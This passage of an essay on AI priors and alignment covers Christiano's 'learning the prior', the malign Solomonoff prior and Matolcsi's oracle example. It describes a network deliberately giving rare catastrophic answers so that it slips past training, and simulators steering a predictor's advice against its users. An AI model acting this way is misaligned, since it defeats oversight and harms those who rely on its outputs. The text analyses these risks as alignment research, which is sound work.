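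Dai had described a more basic difficulty in an earlier LessWrong discussion about how to extract a person's preferences. His preferences seemed to depend on the ultimate nature of reality. He thought reality consisted of all possible mathematical structures, but he couldn't say what he wanted until he knew exactly what that meant. If an AI recorded his weights before then, they would be weights on a list of worlds he hadn't finished defining. On the caring reading, the AI would need a way to extend his weights to worlds he had never thought of, and he might reject the result.

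### Learning a prior from human judgement

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a way to give a machine a human prior. A neural network doesn't explicitly assign weights to possible worlds, but when several patterns fit its training data, the training method favours some over others, and this acts as a prior. Christiano calls it "somewhat strange", since it may favour whichever pattern gives the network the smallest internal numbers, and nobody would choose their beliefs that way. This prior matters most when the network faces questions unlike those it trained on.

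Suppose we have many past questions with answers and want to answer new questions about the coming years. Christiano's method is to search for a text Z, a few pages of models, assumptions and estimates, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the past questions x and their answers y. A human judges how plausible Z is, which gives Prior(Z), and what Z implies about each question. A network learns to imitate these judgements, and then answers the new questions with the best text in hand. It never has to extend a pattern from old questions to new ones by itself, because it also trains on human answers to a sample of the new ones.

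For example, one text has a prior of 0.1 and gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5, while another has a prior of 0.001 and gives each a probability of 0.8. After five questions, the first text scores 0.1 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.0031 and the second 0.001 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.0003. After twenty, the second scores about 120 times higher than the first. The human's prior determines which text scores higher while data are scarce, but fit to the answers later outweighs it. If two texts differ only over whether we live in a simulation, both fit the past answers equally well, so the human's prior determines which scores higher however many questions there are. The method could therefore also capture weights that express caring, although Christiano presents it as a way to make better forecasts.

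Christiano would let Z grow to the size of a library, to go beyond what a human could write, and have two AI systems debate what it implies by quoting short passages to a human judge. He later said in the comments that Z might have to look a lot like the inside of the neural network it was supposed to replace, and that the proposal might in some sense only restate the problem.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pointed out that a network could still deliberately misbehave on rare occasions. If it trains on N answers and then gives 10N more, it could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving none during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average behaviour. Another reader asked how a network with a possibly dangerous prior could safely learn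 a better one, since whatever was steering the network would try to steer the new prior too.

A later post, which BlueDot Impact has released as a podcast reading, explains a simplified version of Christiano's idea, called imitative generalization, and its open questions. *notes on learning the prior* treats Christiano's idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan, and tries to clarify problems that Geoffrey Irving had raised about it. The discussion there links his idea to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. If that problem were solved, people could restrict a system to acting on what they can read in its knowledge base.

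### How simulators could steer a prior

Designers who don't know which weights to choose might default to the universal distribution, also called the Solomonoff prior. Christiano argued that this prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside the worlds it gives weight to could steer its predictions.

Suppose a system uses the universal distribution to predict a stream of data. One program that generates the stream runs our laws of physics and then locates the data. Another runs a different universe with simple laws, where a civilisation wants to influence systems that predict this way. The civilisation copies our stream to a place in its universe that is easy to describe, and the program reads the data from there. If the first program takes 800 bits and the second 780, the second has about a million times the weight. As long as the copy is accurate, no observation reduces this ratio. When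 an important decision depends on the system's next prediction, the civilisation can change the copy so that the prediction leads people to choose what it wants.

The argument assumes that a program that simulates another civilisation can be shorter than one that models the world directly. Christiano thinks this is possible because picking programs at random is a crude way to guess what a world is like, while intelligent agents can work out which worlds contain people whose decisions matter and concentrate on those.

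Matolcsi thinks the universal distribution isn't essential to the argument. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, he imagines humans asking an oracle, an AI system that only makes predictions, whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight some aliens or give in to them. The humans would easily win. But the oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because one civilisation can easily run millions of simulations of an oracle facing such a decision. It expects that the simulators probably want to influence oracles outside simulations, and that their values probably resemble the aliens' more than the humans'. The simulators would therefore show a satisfied president to oracles that recommend surrender. So the oracle predicts that the president will be happier if the humans give in, and they hand over their territory.

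Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in this arrangement. The oracle's evidence about simulations differs from the humans'. A simulation built to fool oracles doesn't need to include a poor farmer's daily life, so the farmer who loses his home has good reason to think he isn't in one. The oracle answers that the farmer doesn't exist apart from the one sentence it has heard from him.

Asking for a probability at all is the larger mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for each real one, so the oracle is 99.9% confident of being simulated. If the decision matters a million times as much outside a simulation as inside, the real case contributes 1,000,000 to what is at stake, and the simulated cases contribute 1,000 in total. The humans should then act almost entirely for the sake of the real case, and fight. Matolcsi makes his own decisions this way. Whenever he writes about simulations,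 he thinks he is probably in one, but he bets as though he weren't.

If weights are values, an AI system that holds the universal distribution as its caring measure isn't making a mistake when simulators influence it. It is serving worlds it cares about, and neither more data nor more intelligence would change that. Demski describes a similar case in which beings in a world with more weight than ours offer to maximise the system's utility function there if it serves alien values here. An updateless system would accept if its weights made the trade worthwhile. He doubts this scenario but finds it quite plausible that some strange universe has enough weight to make such a bargain. A policy-aligned system would accept only if the people it served would approve. If they cared about those worlds too, the deal wouldn't be a failure of alignment.

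Designers could instead try to build a prior that such agents can't exploit. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy considers an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses, but expects it might be very difficult to engineer. If probability measures caring, excluding simulations would also be a moral choice, because some people care about what happens to simulated beings. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* proposes a prior over what the system's user believes about logical and empirical facts, rather than over programs. Like Demski's proposal, it relies on the user's beliefs for safety.

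Matolcsi admits that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term, because there are more ordinary reasons why truthful oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on. Little work from 2025 and 2026 seems to treat an AI system's weights on possible worlds as something to align. Recent alignment research does use the word "prior", but with a different meaning. *Alignment Pretraining* (Cam, Radmard and colleagues, 2025) describes using the first stage of a language model's training to create good "alignment priors". It reports that descriptions of AI in the training text affect how well aligned the model becomes, and that the effect persists through later training. These priors are tendencies to behave in certain ways, so a model could have excellent ones without anyone having decided how much it should care about different possible worlds.
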